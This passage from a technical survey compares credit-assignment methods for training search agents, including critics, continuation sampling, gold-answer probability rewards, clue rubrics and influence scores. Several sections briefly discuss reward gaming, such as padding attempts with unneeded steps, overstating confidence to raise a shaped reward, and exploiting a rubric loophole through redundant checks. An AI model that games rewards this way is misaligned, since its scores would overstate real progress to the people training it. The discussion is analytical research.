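When a well-calibrated critic predicts 0.70, about 70% of attempts succeed. The next table shows how calibration changed with the warm-up for the 7B model. "Separation" is the chance that the critic gives a higher starting prediction to a question within the model's knowledge than to one outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

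| Warm-up | Separation | Calibration error | CARL on HotpotQA | Search-R1 (PPO) on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.238 | 39.2 | 37.5 |
| Randomly chosen attempts | 0.72 | 0.137 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| Full recipe | 0.93 | 0.043 | 47.9 | 42.8 |

CARL's lead grew from 1.7 points to 5.1 as the critic improved. The first two rows are single runs, but three runs of each condition at 3B showed the same order. In those runs, CARL without a warm-up averaged 39.8 over the five tests, slightly below the 40.9 it reached with a good critic and λ = 1. Detailed credit from a bad critic was therefore no better than coarse credit. Smaller changes to the recipe, such as a stricter definition of what the model knows, lowered the score by about a point at most.

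Even the good critic made many mistakes about single steps. An annotator checked 261 cases in which a search by the 7-billion-parameter model had found the needed fact. When the extract kept the fact, the prediction rose in 139 of 175 cases. When the extract lost it, the prediction fell in 62 of 86. The credit did not have the expected sign in almost a quarter of the cases.

At λ = 0, each segment is trained only on its own credit, so later events in the same attempt can't correct such an error. The critic's further training has to correct it. If the critic overrates long search results, the agent will produce more of them, more of those attempts will fail than the critic predicted, and that training will lower its predictions. Until then, the agent learns from mistaken credit. Kumar and colleagues note that the guarantee from potential-based shaping also holds only as the critic stabilizes.

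### Continuing many times from each step

One alternative to a critic is to restart the agent from each step and count the successes, as Math-Shepherd does for mathematics. *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that search the web. It ran eight continuations from each step and scored the step by how much it changed the share that succeeded.

One example is a question about a post that a Cambridge scholar took up in 1820. Before the model issued a query, 75% of the continuations were right. A query that included the scholar's college and the year raised this to 100%, and a query without them lowered it.

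These estimates are unbiased but noisy. Lee and colleagues measured a variance of 0.011 with eight continuations, or a standard deviation of about 0.1. A credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is typically about 0.15. In the two-record problem, the first call has an advantage of only 0.025 when the agent rarely follows up, and eight continuations would almost never detect it. The estimates work better for choosing between two quite different steps. In the study's comparisons, reducing the number of continuations from 32 to 4 changed which step scored higher in only 3.6% of cases.

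The method also takes a lot of compute. One update in Kumar and colleagues' training used 1,280 attempts. With five boundaries in each attempt and eight continuations from each boundary, the same update would need 51,200 continuations. All continuations from a boundary must start with the agent's tools in the same state, which is easy enough when the agent has only searched the web, but much harder when it has been editing files.

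Lee and colleagues ran the continuations only once and used the scores to train a 4-billion-parameter judge on about 2,300 pairs of steps. Training took 16 hours on eight graphics processors, not counting the time for the continuations. The judge then chose the best of four proposed steps while an agent worked. Average accuracy rose by 9.3 points for Qwen3-32B, 3.9 for a specialised research agent and 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge trained on the same data with only good and bad labels raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 1.5 points.

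Part of the gain came from giving the judge a running summary of the attempt. When it was given the full transcript instead, the average score over three of the tests fell from 47.2 to 39.5. The judge was also biased towards more searching. In one case it marked down a correct answer, "mice", because the agent had guessed it without written evidence. The scores improved the choice of steps in these experiments, but the experiments didn't test training an agent on the scores, which Lee and colleagues left for later because of the cost.

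### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference training can train a critic without restarting the agent to generate continuations. If the critic predicts 0.8 after the fifth step of an attempt, that number can help set the target for its prediction after the fourth. Information about the final reward then spreads back to the predictions for earlier steps.

In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a critic this way on 16 complete attempts per task. Training penalizes errors in both the critic's predictions and the change in those predictions from one step to the next. They illustrate why the change matters with an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page where it would comment, but the step is necessary. A perfect prediction of success would already rise at that step, so the penalty on changes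 is best seen as a way to make an imperfect critic more accurate about differences between steps. Removing that penalty lowered performance.

Xi and colleagues compared their method of training a critic with training on labels from 16 continuations per step. The continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, 2.8 times on BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions) and 1.5 times on mathematics. When their critic guided a search through many possible steps on WebShop, the agent succeeded in 76.0% of tasks, compared with 70.5% when the critic was trained on the continuation labels. On BabyAI the scores were 89.8 and 88.3, a small difference for a test with 90 tasks.

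However, the continuation labels in this comparison were crude, because a step counted as good if any of its 16 continuations succeeded. If each continuation has a 20% chance of success, at least one will succeed 97% of the time, so a poor position usually gets the same label as an excellent one. PRInTS, which uses the share of continuations that succeed, would have been a stronger baseline. Xi and colleagues also used their critic to train agents with PPO on two tasks, where the agents improved more steadily than with the other reward models they tried.

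### A critic that sees what the agent can't

A critic is needed only during training, so a trainer can show it information that the agent won't have. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) tested this on a task in which an agent writes a Python function for a person simulated by a larger language model. The request leaves out important details, which the agent can ask about in up to ten rounds. The agent succeeds if its code passes ten hidden tests. Like the first of the two records, an answer about an edge case helps only later, when the agent writes the code.

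The critic sees the reference solution, so it can tell whether a question is about something that matters. Its training uses pairs of attempts at the same task, and it learns to give the steps of the better attempt a higher total score. The score for a step comes from the critic's own word probabilities. It is the average, over the tokens in the step, of

log (probability under the trained critic / probability under an untrained copy)

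These scores don't have to add up to the final reward minus a starting prediction, so nothing prevents an agent from raising its total by adding unnecessary steps. This is less of a problem here because the agent's training compares 16 possible messages at the same point in the conversation and never compares totals.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training with a critic that had the reference solution raised the success rate from 22.4% to 40.4%. A method that compared whole attempts without a critic reached 34.4%. Without the reference solution, training with the critic reached only 31.2%, which was worse than using no critic. The critic also needed more data to be useful, and with 3,000 training examples it did worse than comparing whole attempts.

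Zhou and colleagues found that a critic trained to predict the success rate directly, as CARL's is, chose worse messages on new tasks. They suggest that predicting future success is harder for a language model than comparing actions. Kumar and colleagues' results show that such a critic can work, at least when it has a careful warm-up and the answers are short and factual.

### Credit stops where the agent's ability stops

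A critic trained on an agent's own attempts predicts what that agent will do with a result, so even a perfect critic gives the first of the two records no credit if the agent never opens the second. Sampling continuations from the agent has the same limit. Lee and colleagues discarded steps from which every continuation failed, because those steps show no difference between good and bad choices.

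An agent that almost never completes a chain gives its critic few successes to learn from, and the results from CARL are consistent with this. At 7B, CARL beat Search-R1 with PPO by 6.8 points on questions with two linked facts and 8.0 points on those with three, but by only 3.0 points on those with four, where accuracy rose from 6% to 9%. There were only 75 questions with four linked facts, so the 3.0-point gain is about two more right answers.

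A critic still needs data, because it learns from the same final rewards as any other method, but its predictions carry over from one question to another. After thousands of questions about bands and cities, it can learn that finding the band's name usually leads to success. It can then give a search credit for finding the name in a new question, even if the agent has attempted that question only once.

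The prediction also has to change as the agent learns, because the first record becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at opening the second. Zhang treats a critic's output as a proxy for credit unless someone has checked it against real continuations or interventions. That check would have to be repeated as the agent improves.

A stronger model can supply some of the missing successes. Lee and colleagues ran continuations for the same 400 questions with two Qwen models, and got 240 usable pairs of steps from the 32-billion-parameter model and 169 from the 14-billion-parameter model. But the scores then reflect what the stronger model could do with a result, so a weaker agent trained on them may learn to collect evidence that it can't yet use.

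## Can the known answer show which tool results brought the agent closer to it?

A critic has to learn from experience which results tend to lead to success. For many training questions, the trainer can skip this step because it already knows the right answer. After each tool result, it can measure the probability that a model reading the transcript so far assigns to that answer. Or it can work backwards from the answer to the facts that a search had to find, then check which steps found them.

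### Measuring the probability of the gold answer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, trained search agents by measuring probabilities, and call the method IGPO. After each tool result, a program takes a copy of the transcript and adds a stock sentence saying that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the gold answer. The model writes nothing at this point. It only supplies a probability for each token of the gold answer, and the program averages the logarithms:

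ℓₜ = (1/L) × [log P(first answer token) + … + log P(last answer token)]

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer. The reward for turn t is ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁. If the gold answer is a single token and its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39 (all logarithms here are natural).

IGPO's abstract describes this reward as the change in the answer's probability, as does *A²TGPO* (2026), a later method that builds on IGPO, but IGPO's formula uses the change in the logarithm of that probability. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 are equal changes in probability, but the formula gives a reward of 0.69 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

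The logarithm also discourages bluffing. The agent's own reasoning is part of the transcript, so the agent might raise the probability of an answer just by asserting it. Suppose the evidence makes Copenhagen 60% likely and Aarhus 40%, and confidently asserting Copenhagen would move the model's probabilities to 99% and 1%. The average probability of the right answer would rise from 0.52 to 0.60, so a reward based on raw probability would favour the bluff. But the average logarithm would fall from −0.67 to −1.85.

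IGPO also uses the final reward. It normalises the turn rewards and the final rewards separately within each group of attempts, then gives each turn its own reward plus all the later ones. As with *DeepSeekMath*'s step scores, a search that showed no immediate gain gets credit for the gains that followed it, but so does a call that contributed nothing.

The measurement takes little compute because it gets all the probabilities from one pass through the model, rather than one pass per turn. The program adds a copy of the answer for every turn to the end of the finished transcript and hides from each copy everything that came after its turn.

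Wang and colleagues trained agents with only the final reward (which is ordinary GRPO), only the turn rewards, or both. Averaging their results over three sets of single-fact questions and four sets of multi-hop questions gives these F1 scores, which measure the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the gold answer:

| Reward | 3B: single-fact | 3B: multi-hop | 7B: single-fact | 7B: multi-hop |
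|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final only | 40.5 | 26.2 | 55.6 | 49.2 |
| Turns only | 38.0 | 31.7 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Both | 52.4 | 44.0 | 59.8 | 57.9 |

With turn rewards alone, both models did better on all four multi-hop sets and worse on all three single-fact sets. We would expect this if turn rewards mainly help the agent gather evidence in stages. The two rewards together did much better than either alone, especially at 3B. Wang and colleagues say the 3B model gained more because a weak model's attempts in a group often all get the same final reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

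Other methods change which model estimates the probability or how a fall in it is treated. Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, apply potential-based shaping to estimates from a separate teacher model. They report an average exact-match score 11.8% higher, in relative terms, than PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which trains agents to ask informative questions, sets negative turn rewards to zero so that exploratory steps aren't punished for temporarily lowering the agent's confidence. As a result, penalties for falls no longer cancel the rewards for rises. If the log probability rises by 1, falls by 1 and rises by 1 again, the agent receives a total reward of 2 for a net gain of 1.

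### TRACE: credit for closing the remaining gap

Tao and colleagues trained agents for longer searches, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. Their method, TRACE, differs from IGPO in two main ways. It measures the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the measure doesn't change as the agent learns. The credit for a result also depends on what share of the remaining distance to the answer it closes.

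They define this distance, or gap, as

d = −ℓ + ε

where ℓ is the average log probability of the gold answer's tokens, as in IGPO, and ε is a small constant, 0.1 in training, that keeps the gap above zero. If dₖ is the gap before a call and dₖ₊₁ the gap after its result, the credit is

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A tool result that halves the gap to the known answer gets a credit of 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 1 to 0.5. A result that leaves the gap unchanged gets 0, and one that widens it gets a negative credit. The sum of the credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so extra calls that make no progress can't raise it.

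Suppose an agent searches, opens one of the pages it found, and finds a passage on that page. The gap is 4 at the start, still 4 after the search, 1 after the agent opens the page, and 0.5 after it finds the passage. The search gets no credit, although the agent couldn't have opened the page without it.

TRACE therefore also looks ahead. Each call gets a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two calls:

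(δₖ + 0.8 δₖ₊₁ + 0.64 δₖ₊₂) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64)

The average covers fewer calls near the end of an attempt. For the search, the average is (0 + 1.11 + 0.44) / 2.44, or about 0.64.

| Call | Gap before | Gap after | One-step credit | Credit with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Open | 4 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Find | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The final result enters twice. If A is the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, TRACE adds a multiple of A to the credit of any call whose look-ahead reaches the last tool call. In this short attempt that applies to all three calls, and the multiples are 1.02, 1.28 and 1.6. Every token in a call then gets A plus 0.2 times the call's total credit:

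| Call | Attempt succeeded (A = +1) | All attempts got the same reward (A = 0) | Attempt failed (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | +1.33 | +0.13 | −1.08 |
| Open | +1.47 | +0.22 | −1.04 |
| Find | +1.46 | +0.14 | −1.18 |

Under TRACE, a useful search in a failed attempt still gets a clearly negative score. In a longer attempt, where TRACE's look-ahead would stop before the end, the score would be −0.87, only slightly better than GRPO's −1. TRACE makes the biggest difference when every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO then gives no signal, while TRACE still favours the calls that made progress.

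### Where the credit goes wrong

Tao and colleagues published the one-step credits for ten attempts. In one of them, the agent had to name a manager in the rail industry. It searched, opened two plausible pages that didn't contain the name, and then opened one that did. Applying the look-ahead formula to these credits, before the final result is added, gives:

| Call | One-step credit | Credit with look-ahead |
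|---|---|---|
| Search | +1.63 | +0.06 |
| First wrong page | −1.03 | +0.82 |
| Second wrong page | −1.04 | +2.11 |
| Right page | +6.05 | +6.05 |

The look-ahead gives each call some credit for what follows, on the assumption that the call helped cause it. That is reasonable when an agent searches and then opens a result. Here, though, the agent opened two wrong pages between the search and the right page, so those pages earn credit for coming shortly before the right one, and the search loses most of its credit.

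A penalty can also fall on the wrong text. Another question asked how many of three women shared a surname, and the right answer was 2. The transcript already made this answer probable when the agent searched an incomplete page for "Bush" and found no matches. The agent then answered 0. Tao and colleagues say the call's credit of −4.05 locates the mistake, which was to treat a missing name as evidence. But the agent could make that mistake only after seeing the result, and the credit applies to the earlier text that requested the search, which was a sensible check.

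A similar delay can affect positive credit. The frozen model has to predict the gold answer straight after a tool result, without reasoning first. If the answer requires counting or comparison, the gap may not narrow until the agent writes its conclusion at the start of the next turn, so the next call gets the credit.

TRACE's ratio can also reward an agent for overstating its confidence, which the logarithm alone doesn't. With the Copenhagen and Aarhus figures above, a confident claim raises the average of −log d from 0.29 to 0.70. The final reward wouldn't correct this if the overstatement left the final answer unchanged. Whether trained agents learn to do this is an open question.

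### How much did turn credit improve the agents?

The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents to search. All the agents started from untrained search models and used the same questions, tools and final reward. GSPO is another method that scores only whole attempts. The percentages of right answers were:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GSPO | TRACE |
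|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 7.2 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 8.4 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 42.6 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 28.4 points, of which GRPO alone produced 22.8. Turn credit added the other 5.6, about a fifth of the gain. At 30B, turn credit added 6.2 of the 34.2 points (18%) when compared with GRPO, but only 2.9 points (8%) when compared with GSPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from final rewards. The contribution of turn credit was fairly consistent, though. Across this test and three others that used the open web, TRACE averaged 4.5 points above GRPO at 4B and 5.6 points above it at 30B.

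How the credit is calculated seems to matter. With the 4-billion-parameter model, simple differences in log probability, as in IGPO, raised the score from 30.0 to 32.4. Dividing each difference by the gap before the call gave 34.6, and the log ratio gave 35.5.

The length of the look-ahead had a larger effect. The score was 30.0 without turn credit, 34.7 and 35.6 with two moderate look-aheads, and only 28.9 with the longest. Tao and colleagues suggest that a long look-ahead adds noise from loosely related later turns, as in the rail example.

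Each result comes from a single training run, and Tao and colleagues advise treating small differences only as a sign of direction. One of their evaluation sets has 830 attempts, so chance in the test alone would typically move the difference between two scores by more than 2 points, and differences between training runs would add to that. The rise from 34.6 to 35.5 is therefore weak evidence for the log ratio, but the fall from 35.6 to 28.9 is probably real.

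If so, the look-ahead helps with only some enabling calls. It can connect a search to the page the agent opens next, but if the agent finds one fact on its fifth call and the matching fact on its twentieth, the fifth call gets no look-ahead credit. Extending the window that far would also credit the unrelated calls in between.

### Why do first searches often show the largest gains?

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the first search showed a substantial gain on average, though we might expect little gain if early results often matter only in combination with later ones.

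Their method scores each search by comparing the log probability of the gold answer given the real search results with its average given three sets of random results, taken from searches for other questions. Everything earlier in the transcript stays the same. By the end of training, a 3-billion-parameter agent's searches had these average gains:

| Search | Single-fact questions | Multi-hop questions |
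|---|---|---|
| First | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Third | – | 0.31 |

One reason is that a multi-hop question doesn't always need several pages. One of their examples asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The first search was meant to identify Wilhelm Wundt, but the page it returned also named his father, Maximilian. The gain was 1.52 for that search and 0.74 for the next, which mostly confirmed the answer.

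Agents also choose when to search again. An agent that finds the answer at once can stop, so third searches come disproportionately from attempts in which the first two didn't settle the question. The gains from these searches might be small because the questions are hard, even if the results are as good as those from earlier searches.

The average gain can be positive even when many searches show no gain. Partway through training, the average was positive, but 36% of searches had gains between −0.5 and +0.5, and about another 27% were below −0.5. Well over half the searches therefore showed no clear benefit when they returned. Some of the low-scoring searches may have been enabling, but these results don't show how many were enabling and how many were just bad.

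IG-Search ignores gains between −0.5 and +0.5 to avoid penalizing good queries by accident. For example, a search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed returned results that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. With those results, the model gave the right answer, 1889, a slightly lower probability than it did with random pages, so a good query got a raw score of −0.24. But ignoring small gains also means that an enabling search with no gain gets no credit of its own. Since the method doesn't look ahead, such a search gets credit only through the advantage it shares with the rest of the attempt.

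Liang and colleagues reduce larger negative scores to a tenth of their size. When they applied these scores in full, the agent learned to avoid the penalty by searching less. Its typical number of searches per attempt fell from 1.85 towards 1, and its average exact match fell from 43.0% to 39.1%. This is direct evidence that penalising searches heavily based on their immediate gain can suppress the searching that multi-hop questions need.

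With these precautions, the scores raised the average from 40.3% to 43.0%. Over three training runs of each, the method beat AutoRefine, which it builds on, by 2.5 points. It beat GiGPO, the best-scoring rival, by only 0.9 points. The credit worked best when it applied only to the words of the query. Applying it to the agent's reasoning as well gave 42.2%, and applying it to everything the agent wrote gave 41.3%.

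A high total gain doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a similar reward, the total gain per attempt averaged 4.06 when the answer was right and 2.10 when it was wrong. The paper warns that easier questions could explain part of the difference. The average gain of 2.10 also suggests that many failed attempts contained useful evidence, which a turn reward should ideally detect.

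### Working back from the answer to the clues

A trainer who knows which facts a question depends on can give credit as soon as the agent finds one, even if that fact doesn't yet make the answer more probable. *StepSearch* (2025), an early step towards this, scores each query by how well it matches reference keywords for one sub-question, and penalises redundant searches. According to Liang and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the sub-questions and keywords.

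Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ABSeeker*, recover the facts by searching. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, receives the question and its verified answer, and looks on the web for the evidence that connects them. The result is a list of clues. The same model then reads each step of an agent's attempt, together with the clues, and scores it. Every step starts at 1.0, and the scorer adds or subtracts points:

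| What the step does | Change |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Correctly rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the right answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

Several changes can apply to one step, but the final score must stay between 0 and 2.

In one example, the answer is the skincare brand CeraVe. The six clues include the ingredient ceramides, the fact that L'Oréal bought the brand, and the fact that L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller, graduated in 1904. One attempt failed after 64 steps:

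- At step 22, the agent connected ceramides with CeraVe and scored 1.8.
- At step 35, it verified both the purchase by L'Oréal and the year Schueller graduated. This came to 2.6, which the limit reduced to 2.0.
- At step 56, it abandoned the evidence for CeraVe and returned to a wrong candidate, for a score of 0.2.
- At step 64, it submitted a wrong answer and scored 0.

Outcome training would have penalised all four steps equally. A probability measure might also have missed the graduation date, which is little help in identifying a skincare brand until the agent knows that Schueller founded the company that bought the brand. The clue list marks the date as relevant for the scorer.

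Lu and colleagues use the scores in two stages. The model first learns to imitate 8,500 recorded attempts, including 3,000 failed ones, with more weight on high-scoring steps. A step that scores 2 counts about seven times as much as one that scores 0. In the second stage, the model makes its own attempts, and GRPO trains it on the step scores instead of a single final reward. Each step's credit is its own normalised score plus a quarter of the next step's, a sixteenth of the one after that, and so on. The final result affects only the last step's score, so it has almost no influence on the credit for much earlier steps.

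The agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, was tested against versions with ordinary training at each stage. BrowseComp is a set of difficult web research questions and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart; the other columns are tests of research and general assistance. The scores, in percent, were:

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-2505 | xbench-2510 | GAIA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
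| Ordinary imitation | 28.5 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 27.0 | 66.0 |
| Weighted imitation | 30.8 | 31.8 | 72.0 | 35.0 | 72.8 |
| Weighted imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 33.5 | 36.3 | 75.0 | 41.0 | 77.7 |
| Weighted imitation, then GRPO with step scores | 37.3 | 39.1 | 77.0 | 46.0 | 81.6 |

The agents in the last two rows were trained from the same model, so the difference between them shows that step scores added between 2 and 5 points during reinforcement learning. On BrowseComp, step scores account for 3.8 of the 6.5 points gained in that stage. This is a much larger share than in TRACE, probably because ABSeeker's agent had already learned by imitation the basics of searching, whereas much of the gain for TRACE's agents came from learning to use the tools at all.

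ABSeeker reaches its highest BrowseComp score, 55.3%, when the agent can clear its transcript up to five times if it becomes too long. This adds 18 points without any change in training.

The comparison doesn't show how much the clues contribute, because Lu and colleagues didn't test the same scorer without them. The rubric also has a loophole, since an agent can earn 0.8 for verifying a clue it has already found, and a redundant search still gets the neutral score of 1.0. Agents trained with step scores made longer attempts than those trained with ordinary GRPO. Lu and colleagues see this as better exploration, and the higher accuracy supports that interpretation, but repeated checking could account for some of the extra steps.

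A simpler way to use intermediate facts is to reward the agent for reaching particular entities, meaning people, places or things. Lu and colleagues describe two such systems, SAPO and MindDR, which measure how close an entity is to the answer in a graph of facts, or how many of the expected entities appear in the attempt. The researchers object that an agent can mention the right entity while reasoning badly about it. Their own scorer addresses this by penalizing the agent for dismissing a correct clue.

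### Several routes, long answers and missing answers

Measuring the probability of the answer works whichever route the agent takes to it. In the Sydney Opera House example, an agent might find Jørn Utzon's birthplace in a biography or in a list of architects from Copenhagen, and either page would make "Copenhagen" more probable.

A clue list comes from one route to the answer. Lu and colleagues rely on questions that have one verifiable answer and whose conditions together imply a single path of evidence. If a question has another good route, steps along it would usually get the neutral score. That is fairer than marking them wrong, but if other attempts in the group found listed clues, normalisation would place these steps below the group's average, so training would still favour the recorded route. A trainer could collect clues for several routes, but this would take more searching.

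Probability measures can misjudge a tool result when the answer can be worded in several ways. IG-Search averages the log probabilities of up to three accepted versions of an answer. Suppose a model gives "New York City" and "NYC" a probability of 0.3 each, and a search result changes these to 0.90 and 0.05. The chance of a right answer has risen from 0.6 to 0.95, but the average log probability has fallen by 0.35, so the search looks harmful. Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm would avoid this. Similarly, Hu and colleagues group the model's possible answers by meaning before calculating the gain.

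Progress is harder to detect when the answer is long. Suppose the right answer is a 1,000-token change to a program, and a tool result raises the probability of five crucial tokens from 1% to 90% each. Averaged over the whole answer, the gain in log-probability is only 0.02 per token. The same improvement to one token of a four-token answer would give 1.12. Many correct programs may also look nothing like the reference, and progress towards one of them might not make the reference more probable. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unreliable for code and open-ended requests, and suggest signals based on running the program or checking separate sub-goals.

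Some tasks allow a trainer to replace the single answer with a list of things to find. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains a model to ask users about their needs and measures how many relevant details the model has drawn out. It rewards each question for the new details it brings out, up to a limit. That reward misses the question's later effects, so the paper adds the average final score of several continuations from that point, sampled from a graph of conversations prepared in advance. A question therefore also gets credit for what it makes possible later, but only within the conversations the graph contains.

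Trainers often grade long research reports with a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished text. *DR Tulu* (2025) combines rubric scores with a reward for the number of searches, which reaches its maximum at three searches. The search reward encourages an agent to look for more than one source, but it treats a useless search the same as a decisive one.

Both approaches require a known answer. Liang and colleagues suggest using the most common answer among the agent's own attempts instead, though they haven't tested this. When that answer is wrong, this would reward evidence that supports the mistake. *InfoPO* (2026) needs no answer because it compares the probability of the agent's next action with and without the feedback the agent has just received. This can credit an enabling result immediately, since a band's name changes the next query even if it reveals nothing about the city. But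 the measure alone gives just as much credit to a result that misleads the agent.

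## How can one tell whether later steps used an earlier result?

A trainer can also judge a tool result by what the agent went on to do with it. This can work without a gold answer. But "the agent used the result" can mean three different things:

- The result was present. Its text was in the transcript when the agent chose a later step.
- The result influenced that step. Without it, the agent would probably have written something else.
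- Success depended on the result. Without it, the agent would have been less likely to complete the task.

A transcript directly shows only presence.

### Presence, influence and dependence

The earlier result may not even have been in the agent's context, so this needs checking too. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) notes that many programs truncate long tool outputs or write them to files that the agent has to open, and that agents rarely ask for the rest.

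A result can be present without influencing later steps. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) put a file containing a solution in the agent's working directory. Agents often found the file and then ignored it. A judge model classified these attempts and found that, on SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b failed to acknowledge the solution in 96.8% of them and GLM-4.7 in 98.5%. No agent avoided the file because it suspected a trap. Failing to acknowledge the solution doesn't prove that it had no influence, but an agent that had taken in a complete solution would probably have done something with it.

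An agent's comments about a result can also mislead, because the agent may not act on them. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), search agents judged how useful their results were. After five "useless" verdicts, unaided agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters stopped searching and answered on at most 3% of questions. They had no good reason to keep searching, since a rule that forced them to act on their verdicts improved their scores.

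A result can also influence the agent without affecting its success. Suppose the agent in the Sydney Opera House example already knows that Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen, but searches anyway and writes, "The biography confirms Copenhagen." The page changed the wording of that step but not the answer. The answer would also be the same if the agent needed the information but would have found it on another page had the search failed.

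Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act, such as whether a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. In controlled tests, agents sometimes retrieved relevant information but acted without the decisive evidence. An agent can therefore issue a correct refund without having seen the evidence that justifies it, so a correct outcome doesn't show that the agent relied on that evidence.

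A task's success can also depend on a tool call whose result doesn't influence any later step. For example, an agent may have to log in to complete a task, even if the confirmation message has no effect on what it writes next.

### Following a value through the transcript

The simplest test is to check whether a value from the earlier result reappears in a later step. If a search returns "Buzzcocks" and a later query contains "Buzzcocks", the query probably used the search result.

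*SAP* (2026) builds a graph of conversations with tool use that links each argument of a call to the place where its value first appeared, in a user message or an earlier tool result. This kind of tracing can find uses that come well after the result. The method also records the distance in turns, so an argument used in turn 3 whose value first appeared in turn 1 has a distance of 2. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) describes a similar method that ignores values shorter than three characters and uninformative words such as status labels. A language model then checks whether each remaining match makes sense.

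Matching can find false links. If two charges are both for $49.99, an agent that has read only the first may refund the right amount for the second. Lin, Cao and colleagues avoid this by recording which charge each fact describes, so the amount of one charge can't count as evidence about the other. But their record shows only what information was available to the model, which might have guessed the amount or remembered it from training.

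Matching can also miss real links. In the two-record problem, the agent reads an A in each record and answers "match". The answer depends on both As but repeats neither. A search that rules out a candidate may leave no trace except that the candidate never comes up again. *AgentTrails* (2026) keeps exact references separate from weaker evidence, such as shared search terms, and notes that the field still needs benchmarks with verified dependencies to measure how good these graphs are.

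### CIPO: hiding the result from the next step

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, measure influence with the model's own probabilities. Their method, CIPO, takes the reasoning and query that the agent actually wrote after a search and asks how likely the model was to write them with and without access to the search results. The score is

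sₜ = (1/m) × [log π(aₜ₊₁ | hₜ, Eₜ visible) − log π(aₜ₊₁ | hₜ, Eₜ hidden)]

Here Eₜ is the text that the search returned, hₜ is everything before it, aₜ₊₁ is the agent's next reasoning and query, and m is the number of tokens in aₜ₊₁. The program hides Eₜ by stopping the tokens of aₜ₊₁ from attending to it at every layer. Eₜ stays in place, so the rest of the transcript doesn't change. This takes one extra scoring pass and no new attempts, and it lengthened training steps by 4.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

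Suppose the next step is 20 tokens long, and one of those tokens is the name of the band behind *Love Bites*. The model gives that token a probability of 0.9 with the search results visible and 0.01 with them hidden. If the other tokens are equally likely either way, the score is log(90)/20, or about 0.22. The search gets this score even though the name doesn't yet answer the question.

As with InfoPO, the score does not distinguish good influence from bad. Before division by m, its average over the steps the model might write is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ is never negative, so any result that changes what the agent is likely to write receives credit on average. That would include the page about the song "Instinct", which led an agent to the wrong answer about two magazines.

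Guo and colleagues add a final reward for the answer to counter this. Each turn then gets its own reward plus all later ones, as in IGPO, the method based on the gold answer's probability. They describe the influence score as credit for reasoning that uses evidence, but their formula gives the score for a search result to the turn that requested the search and the turns before it, not to the turn that used the result.

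They trained two Qwen models and tested them on seven sets of questions, three of which supplied no training data. The table shows average F1 scores, along with a judge model's estimate of how many of the 7-billion-parameter agent's attempts relied on supporting or irrelevant evidence:

| Reward | 3B: F1 | 7B: F1 | 7B: used supporting evidence | 7B: used irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
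| Final answer only | 33.6 | 37.2 | 21.9% | 11.3% |
| Influence only | 39.3 | 43.0 | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Both | 45.6 | 50.4 | 60.7% | 9.1% |

Training on influence alone made the agent respond to everything, including irrelevant text. With the final reward as well, it became more selective.

The first row makes the gain look too large, because its F1 scores are identical to those listed for the Search-R1 baseline. When Guo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO, it scored 42.9. Influence alone therefore did about as well as the final reward alone, and combining the two scored 7.5 points higher than GRPO.

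CIPO also beat IGPO by 4.7 points at 7B. Its average lead was 6.9 points on the four multi-hop sets and 1.9 on the other three. That fits the idea that rewarding influence helps with results, such as identifiers, that don't yet point to the answer. But IGPO averaged 58.7 over seven sets in its own developers' experiments, against 45.7 in this comparison, so the ranking may depend on the search engine and the training budget.

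Another experiment kept the final reward the same but changed which text the program hid when it calculated the score. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the F1 score was 45.6 when the program hid the full search results, 44.8 when it hid only the passages that supported the right answer, and 38.2 when it hid a random stretch of the transcript. The F1 score was lowest, at 34.5, when the program hid only the unhelpful passages, which rewards the agent for responding to them.
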